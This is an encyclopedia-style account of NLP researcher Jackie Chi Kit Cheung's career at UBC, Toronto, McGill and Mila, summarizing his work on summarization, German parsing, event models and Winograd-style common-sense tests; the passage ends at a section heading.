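# Jackie Chi Kit Cheung: career and research from Toronto to McGill and Mila

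## Education, posts and funding

Jackie Chi Kit Cheung is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse and produce human language. He is an associate professor in the School of Computer Science at McGill University in Montreal. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research award under Canada's national AI strategy, and helps direct research at Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. He has worked on automatic summarization, the use of programs to shorten texts, since he was an undergraduate. According to McGill's *Biographical Sketch*, he now focuses on computational pragmatics and the evaluation of NLP systems. Pragmatics is the study of how context shapes what an utterance conveys beyond its literal meaning. For example, a guest who says the room is cold may be asking someone to shut the window.

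Cheung studied computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) from 2004 to 2008, with minors in linguistics and German, and Giuseppe Carenini advised his honours work. He then went to the University of Toronto, where Gerald Penn supervised both his M.Sc. (2008–2010) and his Ph.D. (2010–2014). He became an assistant professor at McGill in January 2015 and an associate professor in 2021. McGill's directory page *Jackie Cheung*, marked as updated on 23 November 2026, still lists him as an associate professor.

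### Summarizing opinions at UBC

Extractive summarization copies whole sentences from the source text, while abstractive summarization composes new ones. Cheung's first research was on when the choice between the two matters. An early version, Cheung's *Summarization of Evaluative Text*, is one of the 2007 final reports for a course that Carenini taught. Carenini and Cheung published the study in June 2008 as *Extractive vs. NLG-based Abstractive Summarization of Evaluative Text*, at a conference on language generation.

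The material was 101 Amazon reviews of a DVD player, the Apex AD2600. Carenini and Cheung suspected that extraction would do worst where customers disagreed, since a copied sentence carries one person's view and cannot express a split. To test this they needed a number for disagreement. Human annotators had already marked each opinion in the reviews with the feature it concerned and a score from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). For a feature with n opinions, let S be the sum of the scores with their signs dropped, and let θ be the share of S that comes from positive opinions. The controversiality of the feature is then

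S × H(θ) / 3n, where H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂ (1 − θ).

H is the entropy of the split between praise and complaint, which equals 1 when the two weigh the same and 0 when all the weight lies on one side. The rest of the formula scales the result by how strongly people felt. Two opinions of +3 and −3 give a controversiality of 1, +2 and −2 give about 0.67, and +1 and +3 give 0, because those two customers differ only in how enthusiastic they are. Ordinary variance treats +1 and +3 as just as far apart as −1 and +1, so the two researchers rejected it. The score for a whole set of reviews is an average over features, with more weight on those that drew more opinions.

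They then picked ten sets of 30 reviews, five with scores between 0.83 and 0.88 and five with scores of 0, and had two programs summarize each set in about 80 words. The abstractive program filled in sentence templates from the annotated scores. One of its summaries begins "Customers had mixed opinions about the Apex AD2600". The extractive program copied one strongly opinionated sentence for each of the features that reviewers discussed most. Its summary of the same reviews opens with one buyer's complaint, "When we tried to hook up the first one , it was broken", followed by a different customer's praise for the build quality.

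Twenty university students, playing the part of Apex employees, read the reviews for half an hour and rated both summaries on ten questions. On a five-point scale, the abstractive summaries averaged 3.93 and the other summaries 2.87 where customers disagreed, compared with 3.57 and 3.02 where they agreed. The gap was about twice as wide for the controversial reviews, as Carenini and Cheung had predicted.

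The evidence for that prediction is thin, though. The abstractive program was clearly better on language and overall quality, but not on content. There was no significant effect in the standard test for whether its lead depended on controversiality. A simpler test, based on the number of questions out of eight on which the gap widened, did support the prediction (p = 0.035), but the same twenty people had answered all eight questions, so the results were hardly independent. When participants were asked which summary they preferred, their answers did not differ significantly between the two levels of controversiality. One participant complained that the abstractive summary reported agreement on some features where there was none. Carenini and Cheung called for further studies on other texts and systems.

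Cheung's honours thesis, *Comparing Abstractive and Extractive Summarization of Evaluative Text* (2008), went on to propose a way of combining the two strategies. He borrowed the p-median problem from the theory of where to put warehouses and shops. The problem is to choose p sites that minimize the total distance from customers to the sites that serve them. In his version, a few selected points represent all the others in the reviews, and the same calculation can also be used to choose whether to express a point by quoting or by composing. In the acknowledgements he thanks Carenini, who "introduced me to the world of research".

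### Parsing German at Toronto

At Toronto, Cheung's early work with Penn drew on his two minors. Parsing means recovering a sentence's grammatical structure, usually as a tree whose branches do not cross. This method often doesn't work for German, because the language's freer word order can separate the parts of a phrase. *Anna hat gestern den Brief gelesen* and *Den Brief hat Anna gestern gelesen* both mean that Anna read the letter yesterday, but the subject and object are in different places.

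German sentences have a fixed sequence of larger slots, which linguists call topological fields. In both sentences, a single constituent comes first, followed by the finite verb *hat*, a middle field, and the participle *gelesen*. In *Topological Field Parsing of German*, Cheung and Penn (2009) aimed to find these slots automatically. They used the Berkeley parser without adjusting it for German. This existing program refines its own grammar by repeatedly splitting grammatical categories and merging back the splits that do not help.

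After training on 20,894 newspaper sentences, the parser achieved an F1 score of 95.15% on 2,089 test sentences. F1 combines the share of the parser's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. The parser was given correct part-of-speech labels for this result, and scored 93.35% without them. It scored 99.75% on the position of the finite verb, but only 82.73% on the field at the end of a clause, where German puts long phrases and many kinds of relative clauses.

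Cheung and Penn soon met one of the difficulties of using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule for comparing systems. On a second collection of German sentences, Becker and Frank had earlier reported 91.8% for their own parser on sentences of up to 40 words, while the Berkeley parser reached 90.81%. But when Cheung and Penn ran both parsers on the same sentences, Becker and Frank's scored only 88.83%, which reversed the ranking. Becker and Frank had corrected their test sentences by hand, and Cheung and Penn could not obtain the exact division of the data.

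In their 2010 paper *Entity-Based Local Coherence Modelling Using Topological Fields*, the pair applied topological fields to putting sentences in a sensible order. Entity-based models assess whether a text is coherent by tracking the people and things in it from sentence to sentence. To do this well, a program has to handle coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing. In "Anna read the letter. She burned it", *she* corefers with *Anna* and *it* with *the letter*.

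### Fellowships and the move to McGill

For his doctorate, Cheung turned from word order to meaning. His Toronto page, *Jackie Chi Kit Cheung*, describes a three-step plan: observe statistical patterns of language use, develop algorithms that reason with representations of meaning derived from those patterns, and use the results to generate text, such as summaries. He calls this approach to meaning distributional semantics. It represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the word appears. *Doctor* and *physician* both appear near *patient*, *hospital* and *prescribe*, so their vectors are similar, and a program can treat the words as related without a dictionary. His thesis applied this idea to summarization, and he interned twice at Microsoft Research while working towards it.

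CIFAR's French-language *Jackie Chi Kit Cheung* dates his Alexander Graham Bell Canada Graduate Scholarship, from the federal Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), to 2012–2013. He then held a Facebook Fellowship for 2013–2014. In Facebook Research's *Jackie C.K. Cheung*, he wrote that the fellowship let him work without worrying about money and paid for conferences he could not otherwise have attended. Through the fellowship, he also visited the company's campus to present his work to its engineers. He was then finishing his Ph.D. before starting at McGill, and said he looked forward to starting his own research group to pursue semantics and language generation.

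At McGill he became co-director of the Reasoning and Learning Lab. The lab's page *Jackie Chi Kit Cheung*, from his time as assistant professor, listed his projects as extracting events from text, automatic summarization, and using outside knowledge to help programs understand language. CIFAR's page *Jackie Chi Kit Cheung*, written after his chair was renewed in 2023, still lists him as co-director and adds applications in education, health and language revitalization. He is also a regular member of the Centre for Research on Brain, Language and Music, according to its page *Jackie Cheung*.

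### Mila and the CIFAR chair

Mila grew out of a laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded at the Université de Montréal in 1993. It took its present form in 2017 as a collaboration between that university and McGill, and became a non-profit organisation in 2018, according to Mila. It has 197 faculty members, according to its *2024-25 Impact Report* (2025). Mila is a research institute rather than a university, so its professors keep their university jobs and their students take university degrees. Research students need both admission to an affiliated university and a supervisor among Mila's academic members (Mila, 2024).

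Those academic members are either core or associate, and Cheung is a core member. His CIFAR chair is the best evidence of when he joined. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the federal government's Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which began with $125 million and three institutes: Mila, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR's *L'ICRA annonce la création du comité consultatif scientifique international* describes the process for appointing about 50 chairs across the three. The institutes nominated candidates, an international committee of scientists assessed them, and CIFAR's board received the recommendations. Cheung was appointed in 2018, so he had joined Mila by then, at most about a year after McGill became a partner.

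A chair gives its holder dedicated research funding for a renewable term. CIFAR renewed Cheung's in 2023. The scheme has grown since it began, and CIFAR (2025) reported 126 chairs in 2024–2025.

Cheung later became associate scientific co-director of Mila. He held the post by 12 June 2024, when it appeared on *Jackie Chit Kit Cheung*, a speaker page from the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). In August 2026, Mila's *Jackie Cheung* listed him as "Associate Scientific Director", alongside his consulting post at Microsoft Research; McGill and CIFAR both write "co-director". The "co-" fits Mila's description of the role as shared by several people. When Bengio stepped down as scientific director in March 2025, Mila (2025) said that his interim replacement, Laurent Charlin, would organise the institute's research with the associate scientific co-directors, the Scientific Council and the faculty.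 Hugo Larochelle became permanent scientific director that September, and he chairs the council and is in charge of the strategic direction of research (Mila, 2025).

### Advising, lecturing and the 2025 grant

While an assistant professor, Cheung also advised Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research arm, as it prepared to open a Montreal laboratory. His current McGill and Mila profiles do not list the role. In an interview for RBC Borealis' video series *Northern Frontier*, he argued that defining a problem correctly matters more than solving an ill-defined one.

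He made a similar argument in a June 2024 lecture on how to tell what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can do. Researchers and journalists had been making conflicting claims that these models "can do X" or "know Z". In the abstract that UQAM published, Cheung argued that the field had no clear and consistent standards for drawing such claims from experimental results. For example, a model may score well on a benchmark of exam questions because its training data included similar questions, and the score alone does not distinguish this from real competence in the subject.

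Cheung's most recent grant is $300,000 from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of Canada (SSHRC), running from 1 November 2025 to 31 October 2028. The entry in the federal register of grants, Government of Canada's *Canada-France Calls for Proposals on Artificial Intelligence*, lists it under a scheme for interdisciplinary projects on generative AI or the security and safety of embedded AI, meaning AI built into devices and other equipment. SSHRC more broadly aims for such partnerships to connect researchers in the social sciences and humanities with public, private and non-profit organisations that can use their results. The entry does not describe Cheung's project.

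## The Toronto thesis on summarization and word meaning

Most summarization programs of the early 2010s found the most frequent words in a set of articles and copied sentences containing them. In his doctoral thesis, *Distributional Semantics for Robust Automatic Summarization* (2014), Cheung argued that this method let programs avoid analysing meaning, and that they would not improve much until they analysed it. He wrote that the field was "nearing the bottom of the barrel" and proposed that distributional semantics, which represents words as vectors, could supply the missing analysis.

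The copying programs relied on centrality, the assumption that a sentence matters if it resembles many others in the source. Copied sentences are grammatical, but they can stop making sense out of context. One automatic summary about the Columbine shootings included the sentence "She said the school was allowing students to stay home" without identifying her or the school. Cheung also drew on psychology to question whether central material is what readers need. In a study Upal published in 2005, people read stories with odd details such as a talking carrot. They remembered fewer of these details when an earlier passage had prepared them by describing how dreams break the laws of nature. What readers find notable depends partly on what they already expect, which a program cannot learn from the source articles alone.

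Logic was the traditional way to give a program such background knowledge. From the facts that all cats like catnip and that Sebastian is a cat, a program can prove that Sebastian likes catnip. But for each new subject, someone has to supply the facts and the translations from sentences into logic. Vectors don't require this work, because a program can compute them from any large collection of text. It compares two words by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is near 1 for words that appear in similar contexts. In the thesis's example, *cat* and *dog* score 0.82. It was less clear whether vectors could help a program recognize that "The patient gained 10 pounds" and "The patient experienced a 10-pound weight gain" report the same fact.

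Gerald Penn, Cheung's supervisor, co-wrote all four papers behind the thesis's main chapters. In the acknowledgements, Cheung thanks Penn for letting him follow his own interests. He credits Graeme Hirst with questions that made him reflect on the nature of research in the field, and Hector Levesque with an outside view from knowledge representation, the study of how to encode facts so that programs can reason with them. Suzanne Stevenson also sat on the committee. The external examiner was Mirella Lapata, whom Cheung calls a great inspiration. Her influence shows in three of the main chapters, which use methods she had developed with Jeff Mitchell, Georgiana Dinu or James Clarke.

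### How people and programs summarized the same news

Cheung compared human and automatic summaries from the 2010 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), where research groups tested their systems on a shared task, to see how far programs were from human writers. The data set has 920 newspaper articles on 46 topics, in categories such as natural disasters, attacks and trials. Eight people and 41 automatic systems had written summaries of at most 100 words. Cheung and Penn had already published the main comparison in *Towards Robust Abstractive Multi-Document Summarization* (2013).

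The unit of comparison was the caseframe, which pairs a word for an event or state with the grammatical role of something attached to it. "Two bomb squad trucks sped to the school" contains the caseframes (speed, subject) and (speed, to). These leave out the trucks and the school, which is useful for comparing reports of different events. For example, (kill, object) indicates any victim, whether the sentence is active or passive. Simple word counts would mostly pick up the names of people and places.

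Cheung first asked how many source sentences a writer had drawn on for each summary sentence. Suppose a summary sentence contains caseframes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the source has three sentences, with caseframes {1, 3, 4}, {2, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 7}. No single source sentence contains all five, but the first two together do, so the score is 2. A program that only copies or shortens sentences should score 1. Cheung ignored caseframes that the source did not contain, and found that the people averaged 1.58 and the programs 1.06. One copying program scored unusually high only because it included datelines that confused the grammatical analysis.

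Cheung found that people's summaries had a lower density of central material than the programs' summaries. He counted the caseframes that were much more common in a topic's articles than elsewhere, such as (charge, object) for the trial of the Unabomber. People used 0.065 of them per word, and the programs used 0.080. Synonyms did not explain the difference, since it remained when he used vectors to merge caseframes with similar meanings (0.062 against 0.071). Because the programs already included more central material than people did, adding even more was unlikely to help. However, a low density does not show that a summary is good. A baseline that copied the opening of the most recent article scored 0.066, and some of the worst systems also had low scores.

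The source articles contained 99% of the caseframes in the programs' summaries, but only 77% of those in the human summaries. When Cheung added articles on other events in the same category, the human figure rose to 98%. With the same number of articles from a different category, it rose to 91%. He concluded that articles about similar events could supply much of what the programs lacked. The 91% result weakens this somewhat, because it shows that 14 of the 21 percentage points came from having more text of any kind. Picking out the right material is also much harder than showing that it exists, since people had used fewer than 0.6% of the event and state words that the related articles could have contributed. Vector similarity to the source helped little in finding the right caseframes, averaging 0.493 for those that people had used and 0.443 for the rest.

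Cheung also examined why people went beyond the source. In about half of the cases (2,413 of 4,745), the source contained the word, but not in that grammatical relation. The words it lacked altogether were rarer, averaging 1.15 million occurrences in a large news collection, compared with 1.77 million for those it contained. The caseframes from outside the source also combined with a narrower range of words. Cheung took this to mean that people were looking for more precise expressions. But common words are more likely to appear in any set of articles, so the missing ones would tend to be rarer whatever the writers' reasons, and his comparison does not rule out this explanation.

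### A test of whether vectors support inference

Before using vectors in a summarizer, Cheung needed a way to tell whether they captured more than the similarity of single words. Researchers usually tested vectors by checking whether their scores for word pairs matched people's judgements, or whether they could be used to pick the right synonym for a verb. Cheung thought that a representation of meaning should above all support inference, however a sentence is phrased.

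His test starts with a relation, such as one company acquiring another, and a pair of names, such as Pfizer and Rinat Neuroscience. The next step is to collect sentences that mention both names. Some state the relation, in very different ways. One uses the verb *buys*, another reports that Pfizer paid several hundred million dollars for the firm, and a headline uses the noun *acquisition*. Others mention both companies for unrelated reasons, for example in a list of firms that had paid someone consulting fees. A good model should give two sentences that state the acquisition a higher similarity score than a pair in which only one does. Both names appear in every sentence, so the model can't use them to tell these pairs apart.

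To get a single number, Cheung averaged the scores for each sentence and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen acquisition sentence would score higher than a randomly chosen non-acquisition sentence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. He used four pairs of names, two for acquisitions and two for birthplaces.

A second task used 295 biomedical questions, such as which protein IL-2 activates. The model ranked the sentences of a document by similarity to the question, and scored 1 if the sentence with the answer came first and 0 if it came last. As a baseline for both tasks, Cheung counted the words two sentences shared, ignoring very common ones. He also tried adding this count to the vector scores.

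| Method | Recognizing the same relation | Finding the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words only | 0.759 | 0.883 |
| Best vector model alone | 0.776 | 0.847 |
| Best combination of the two | 0.771 | 0.901 |

Vectors alone had no significant advantage in recognizing relations, and on the biomedical questions every vector model did worse than counting shared words. Cheung attributed this partly to the names of genes and proteins, which vectors handle poorly. The best combination for each task beat the baseline significantly, but the two combinations used different vector models. Results depended heavily on the method. One model that multiplied word vectors together scored 0.485 on relations, slightly worse than guessing.

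Cheung wrote in the thesis's abstract that current vector methods could support inference "better than a word overlap baseline". Only some of the methods did so, and mainly when they also counted shared words. Still, the results replaced weaker evidence from his 2012 paper with Penn, because he had rerun its tests using vectors from a larger collection of text.

### A model of events and participants

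The next chapter combined vectors with the knowledge about types of news story that the programs had lacked. Existing methods could learn what typically happens in reports of trials, for example, but only from a few hundred articles, too few for reliable statistics about most words. The vectors came from a news collection of more than four billion words. Cheung and Penn had introduced their method for combining the two in 2013, in *Probabilistic Domain Modelling With Contextualized Distributional Semantic Vectors*.

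They called it the Distributional Semantic Hidden Markov Model. A hidden Markov model treats a text as the product of a sequence of unseen states, each of which depends only on the one before. Here the states are events, and the model accounts for an article one clause at a time:

1. It chooses an event for the clause, such as the filing of a criminal charge, with probabilities that depend on the event in the previous clause.
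2. The event generates the clause's main word, perhaps *charge* or *indict*, and a set of slots, which are roles such as suspect or victim.
3. Each slot generates a word for its participant, such as *accused*.
4. Each of these words comes with a vector, which the model draws from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for that event or slot.

For an article of T clauses, let Eₜ be the event in clause t, Hₜ its main word, Sₜₐ its slot number a, and Aₜₐ the participant in that slot. The probability of the whole article is then

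P(H, A, E, S) = P(E₁) × ∏ₜ₌₂…T P(Eₜ | Eₜ₋₁) × ∏ₜ₌₁…T P(Hₜ | Eₜ) × ∏ₜ₌₁…T ∏ₐ P(Sₜₐ | Eₜ) P(Aₜₐ | Sₜₐ).

The terms for Hₜ and Aₜₐ are each the probability of the word multiplied by the probability of its vector. The vectors come from the large news collection, so even if *indict* is rare in the trial articles, its vector can still place it with *charge*. Training requires no labels for the events or slots. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to make the articles more likely.

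Cheung and Penn also adjusted each vector to its sentence, since *cut* means something different in "cut the bread" and "cut his finger". In the most successful version, they multiplied a verb's vector by those of its participants, component by component.

They first tested whether the model could sort the nouns in the human summaries into slots such as time, place and cause, which TAC's annotators had already labelled. The model reached an F1 of 26.5%, compared with 24.3% for PROFINDER, an earlier system from Cheung's work with Microsoft researchers. The same model reached 22.6% without vectors and 23.7% with vectors that did not take the sentence into account. The improvement over PROFINDER is statistically significant, but all of these scores are low.

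Next, Cheung and Penn used the model to choose sentences for a summary. They added sentences one at a time so that the summary's mix of events, slots and words came as close as possible to a target mix. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, the percentage of the words in human summaries that a program's summary also contains. When the target was the mix in the source articles, vectors made almost no difference (32.4 with them, 32.3 without). When they took the target for events and slots from human summaries of other stories in the same category, the score rose to 34.3 with vectors and 32.7 without.

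This fits the earlier comparison of people and programs. Evidence of what people choose to report about similar events helped more than matching the source more closely, which achieved little. It led the model to favour words such as *charge* and *trial* in stories about trials, and to avoid *say*, *be* and *have*. The summaries still consisted of copied sentences.

### Building sentences from scattered parts

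The thesis's last system did compose new sentences. It extended sentence fusion, a method that merges a few sentences with similar content. In Cheung's example, one article reports that the meat processor Bil Mar Foods has announced a recall, and another that an outbreak has led to a recall of hot dogs and cold cuts from its plant. Fusion can combine these into one sentence about the outbreak and the recall. A sentence elsewhere mentions outbreaks "of food-borne illness", but it is too different from the others for fusion to use. Cheung's method, sentence enhancement, can take just that phrase and add it to the result. It has four steps:

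1. A parser analyses the similar sentences into trees that link each word to the words that depend on it. The program joins the trees where they share a word, such as *recall*, to form a graph.
2. The program searches the rest of the source for other uses of the words in the graph and attaches what depends on them. This is how *food-borne illness* comes to be attached to *outbreak*.
3. From this larger graph, the program selects a tree with 11 content words, the average for human summary sentences. It favours informative words and probable grammatical links, and gives no extra credit for repeating a word. It also has to follow rules of grammar, such as keeping both the subject and the object of a transitive verb.
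4. Finally, it puts the words in order. It keeps the source's order for phrases from the same sentence, and otherwise uses the order that is more common for those grammatical roles.

The second step can go wrong because two uses of a word may describe different events. In one article, officers "risked 25 years to life", while in another sentence their conduct "seriously risked the lives of others". To check for this, the program pairs up the participants in the two uses of *risk* and compares their vectors, on the assumption that reports of the same event should involve similar participants. *Officers* and *conduct* get a low score of 0.38. But the check is crude. It treats *life* and *lives* as a perfect match because the program has only one vector for both, although one refers to a prison sentence and the other to people's safety.

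Cheung tested the method by producing one-sentence summaries for the 2010 and 2011 TAC topics. His main measure of content, Pyramid BE, counts the grammatical links that a sentence shares with human summaries and gives more credit for links that several people used. He measured grammaticality by a parser's estimate of how probable each sentence's structure was, where values closer to zero are better. Cheung and Penn published the work in 2014 as *Unsupervised Sentence Enhancement for Automatic Summarization*. The last column below, taken from that paper, gives an upper limit on the content score of any selection from the graph.

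| Method | Pyramid BE | ROUGE-1 | Estimated grammaticality | Upper limit for Pyramid BE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence fusion | 10.61 | 10.07 | −159.31 | 28.00 |
| Enhancement without the event check | 8.82 | 9.41 | −157.46 | 52.97 |
| Enhancement with the event check | 11.00 | 9.76 | −156.20 | 40.30 |

Enhancement with the check scored higher than fusion on Pyramid BE, though not significantly, and lower on ROUGE. Its estimated grammaticality was significantly higher (p = 0.044), but no human judges rated the sentences. The clearest result is that the check significantly raised the content score, from 8.82 to 11.00, even though it discarded a good deal of useful material, as the drop in the upper limit shows. The program was evidently poor at choosing from a large graph and did better when the vectors had removed the least suitable options.

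Even with the check, some sentences came out garbled. One described the government launching an investigation "into Soeharto's wealth by the Attorney General's office" and continued "on the wealth of former government officials", naming both the investigators and the subject twice. Cheung explained that the program evaluated each grammatical link largely on its own, so it did not detect when two links filled the same role.

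In the thesis's abstract, Cheung nonetheless wrote that enhancement produced "more informative and grammatical summary sentences" than fusion, but in the chapter itself he called it only "competitive" in content. In the conference paper, Cheung and Penn used "competitive" in the abstract but wrote in the conclusion that the method improved content. The results support the more cautious wording.

Neural systems later replaced these methods. They learn from many pairs of articles and summaries and write a summary word by word, without separate steps for building graphs or ordering words. However, they introduced the problem of hallucination, which is content that readers cannot infer from the source. They also still had difficulty combining sentences. According to *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020), only 6% of the summary sentences from one well-known neural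 system were fusions, compared with 32% in human abstracts.

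## Research with Microsoft, from internships to tests of common sense

One of the comparison systems in Cheung's thesis was PROFINDER, which he had helped build during his second internship at Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington. According to his McGill University biography, he spent the summer of 2011 in the Speech group with Xiao Li and the spring of 2012 in the NLP group with Lucy Vanderwende and Hoifung Poon. In both projects, a program had to use unlabelled text to discover categories that experts usually defined by hand.

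### Finding patterns in search queries

If someone types "harry potter showtimes boston", a search engine can show cinema times directly if it recognizes the pattern of a film title, the word *showtimes* and a city. Engineers usually wrote such patterns themselves or trained a program on queries that people had labelled. In *Sequence Clustering and Labeling for Unsupervised Query Intent Discovery*, Cheung and Li (2012) described a program that finds the patterns without labelled queries.

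The program looks up the words of each query in Freebase, a database that sorted more than 20 million entities into categories such as cities and car models. It then groups queries whose words belong to similar categories in the same order. Sharing a small category, such as sports cars, counts for more than sharing a large one, such as albums. The program then replaces the words that differ between queries in a group with category names, so "2010 buick regal review" and "2004 audi s4 review" both become YEAR MODEL *review*.

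Gaps in Freebase made this last step difficult. It did not list "09" as a year, but it listed "09", "2004" and "2010" as television episodes. A program that chose the category containing the most words would therefore have picked episodes. Cheung and Li's program allows for some missing entries and favors small categories, so it picks the right one.

The program found more than 1,400 patterns in about 101,000 queries on ten subjects. Three annotators checked each pattern in a large subset, and a majority accepted over 90% of them. However, the annotators saw only patterns for which Freebase confirmed at least two example queries, which probably raised the acceptance rate. The better of two versions covered only 7% of search traffic on average, from 21% for travel to under 0.5% for real estate, where many queries contained street names missing from Freebase.

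### Learning what happens in a news story

PROFINDER looked for patterns in whole articles. In *Probabilistic Frame Induction*, Cheung, Poon and Vanderwende (2013) defined a *frame* as a typical scenario made up of related events and slots for the participants. In a bombing, for example, terrorists set off a bomb, the explosion causes damage and the police investigate. The subject of *detonate* and the object of *investigate* are often the same people, so both belong in a perpetrator slot.

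The input is a set of articles with no labels for frames, events or slots. A parser first divides the articles into clauses and finds each clause's event word and participants. PROFINDER then treats each clause as the result of a series of hidden choices:

1. The clause either belongs to the story or is background, such as a remark about who said something.
2. A story clause has a frame, which depends on the frame of the clause before. It also has an event from that frame, which depends on the previous event unless the frame has just changed.
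3. The event generates its main word and a slot for each participant, and each slot generates a word, as in the hidden Markov model that Cheung later built with Penn. Here each slot also generates a caseframe, such as (kidnap, subject).

Because neighbouring clauses usually concern the same scenario, the model has a built-in preference for staying in the same frame. For a story clause, the probability of moving from frame g to frame f is

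β × 1(f = g) + (1 − β) × T(f | g),

where 1(f = g) is 1 if the frames are the same and 0 otherwise, T is a table of probabilities learned from the articles, and β sets the strength of the preference. If β is 0.5 and the table gives a 0.2 chance of staying, the actual chance of staying is 0.6.

PROFINDER learns its probabilities from the articles in the same way as the later model. Cheung and colleagues chose the number of events and slots using the split-and-merge method of the Berkeley parser, which Cheung had used for German. Each frame starts with one event and two slots, which the program splits and merges during training. A slot for people might split into one for perpetrators and one for victims.

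The main competing method, published by Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky in 2011, grouped related verbs into frames and then grouped their participants into slots. It took several separate steps and retrieved extra text from a large news collection. The first comparison tested how well the programs found perpetrators, victims, physical targets and weapons in MUC-4, a set of reports on terrorism in South America. The second used the human-written summaries from TAC 2010 that Cheung also studied in his thesis. The table gives precision (the percentage of answers that were right), recall (the percentage of right answers that were found) and F1, which combines the two.

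| Test | PROFINDER: precision, recall, F1 | Chambers and Jurafsky: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MUC-4 | 32, 37, 34 | 48, 25, 33 |
| TAC, one learned slot per category | 24, 25, 24 | 58, 6.1, 11 |
| TAC, up to five learned slots per category | 21, 38, 27 | 50, 12, 20 |

PROFINDER and the rival method performed about equally on MUC-4, although PROFINDER needed no outside text. Its lead on TAC was much larger, but there Cheung and colleagues ran their own reimplementation of the rival method without the extra news text. The learned categories were also rather mixed. The most likely words for the perpetrator slot included *guerrilla* but also *police* and *source*, and those for the attack event included *report* alongside *kidnap* and *kill*.

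### The consulting post in Montreal

Cheung later became a consulting researcher at Microsoft Research Montréal, according to CIFAR. It is unclear when he started. He was publishing with Adam Trischler and Kaheer Suleman of the Montreal laboratory by 2018, but their papers from 2018 and 2020 list only McGill and Mila as his affiliations. It is also unclear whether he still holds the post. Mila listed it in August 2026, but his McGill biography does not. The omission is weak evidence that he has left, because the biography's list of positions covers only his degrees, academic jobs and internships.

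Much of the joint work concerned common sense. Alexandra Olteanu had joined the collaboration by 2021, when she, Trischler, Suleman, Cheung and the McGill students Ali Emami and Ian Porada published a test of how adjectives change the plausibility of an event. Olteanu and Cheung have also worked together on benchmark design.

### Answering Winograd problems with a search engine

Emami's doctoral research with Cheung began with the problem of working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak", *he* is the man. If *weak* is replaced with *heavy*, *he* is the son. Both are male and singular, so grammar doesn't settle which one is meant, but anyone who knows about lifting gets it right. Hector Levesque, who later advised Cheung on his thesis, proposed such pairs of sentences as a test of machine understanding in 2010. He named it the Winograd Schema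 Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. Random guessing would score 50%, and people scored 92% in one study.

Emami, De La Cruz and colleagues (2018), in *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning*, assumed that there was too much common sense to store in a database or a neural network of the time. Their program searched the web for it instead, in four stages:

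1. It splits the sentence into its parts: the two candidates, the pronoun, and the phrases "couldn't lift" and "was so weak".
2. It sends the two phrases, along with variants and synonyms, to a search engine. It excludes pages that contain the word *Winograd* or the first candidate, so that it does not simply find the test sentence.
3. It keeps results in which two expressions refer to the same person or thing, such as "I was so weak that I couldn't lift".
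4. It works out whether the weak person in each result is the one lifting or the one being lifted, and adds up the evidence for each side.

A result earns between 2 and 4 points. Longer search phrases score higher, and so do phrases in the same order as in the original. For this problem the program found 109 sentences, which gave 97 points to the person lifting and 72 to the person being lifted, so it correctly chose the man. Some of the evidence was poor. For example, "It hurts to lift my leg and its kind of weak" counted towards the son, because the leg is both the weak thing and the thing being lifted.

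Emami's program answered 119 of the 273 standard problems correctly. Its F1 was 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the best earlier system, but random guessing also gives an F1 of 0.5. The earlier system was right on 92% of the problems it attempted, but it attempted few. Emami's program attempted almost three quarters of the problems and was right on 60% of those it attempted. With random guesses for the rest, its accuracy would have been 57.1%. A group of language models that other researchers introduced at about the same time reached 63.7%.

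### Test sentences in the training text

Language models soon did far better, and by November 2019 one had reached 90.1%. These models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include the test sentences or others very like them. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, examined whether such overlap explained the high scores of two models, BERT and RoBERTa. For each problem, they searched the training text for sentences with the same two key phrases, in the same order and within ten words of each other.

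| Model | All 273 problems | With similar training sentences | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.4% | 79.2% (53 problems) | 69.5% (220 problems) |
| RoBERTa | 91.2% | 91.7% (252 problems) | 85.7% (21 problems) |

Both models did better on problems with similar training sentences, and on two other collections of pronoun problems the gaps were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Emami and colleagues reported the differences in the table as statistically significant. But the groups are small (RoBERTa's 85.7% is 18 right answers out of 21), and an ordinary chi-squared test on these counts gives p-values of about 0.16 for BERT and 0.35 for RoBERTa, neither of which is significant. Emami and colleagues also warned that the problems with similar training sentences might be easier for some other reason.

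Exact copies did not seem to help. Of the 29 problems with the closest matches, 26 appeared word for word in the training text, often because someone was writing about the challenge, but RoBERTa did slightly worse on these 29 than on the rest. A copy of the sentence about the man and his son is as ambiguous as the original, but the pronoun reveals the answer in a similar sentence about Tom, who could not lift Melissa because *she* was so heavy.

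The researchers then built a larger test, KnowRef-60K, from 64,301 pronoun problems in Reddit comments, a source that was not in the models' training text. BERT scored 67.9% and RoBERTa 76.6%, and having similar sentences in the training text made little difference to either score. RoBERTa's score was well below its 91.2% on the original challenge but still well above chance, so overlap with the training text could not explain all of its ability.

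These tests are now mostly of historical interest as measures of common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), which several of the challenge's creators and early promoters helped write, accepts that programs solved it without acquiring general common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a 2011 email to Ernest Davis, one of the challenge's creators, that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of problem while leaving language understanding as a whole unsolved.

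### Porada's thesis on what coreference tests measure

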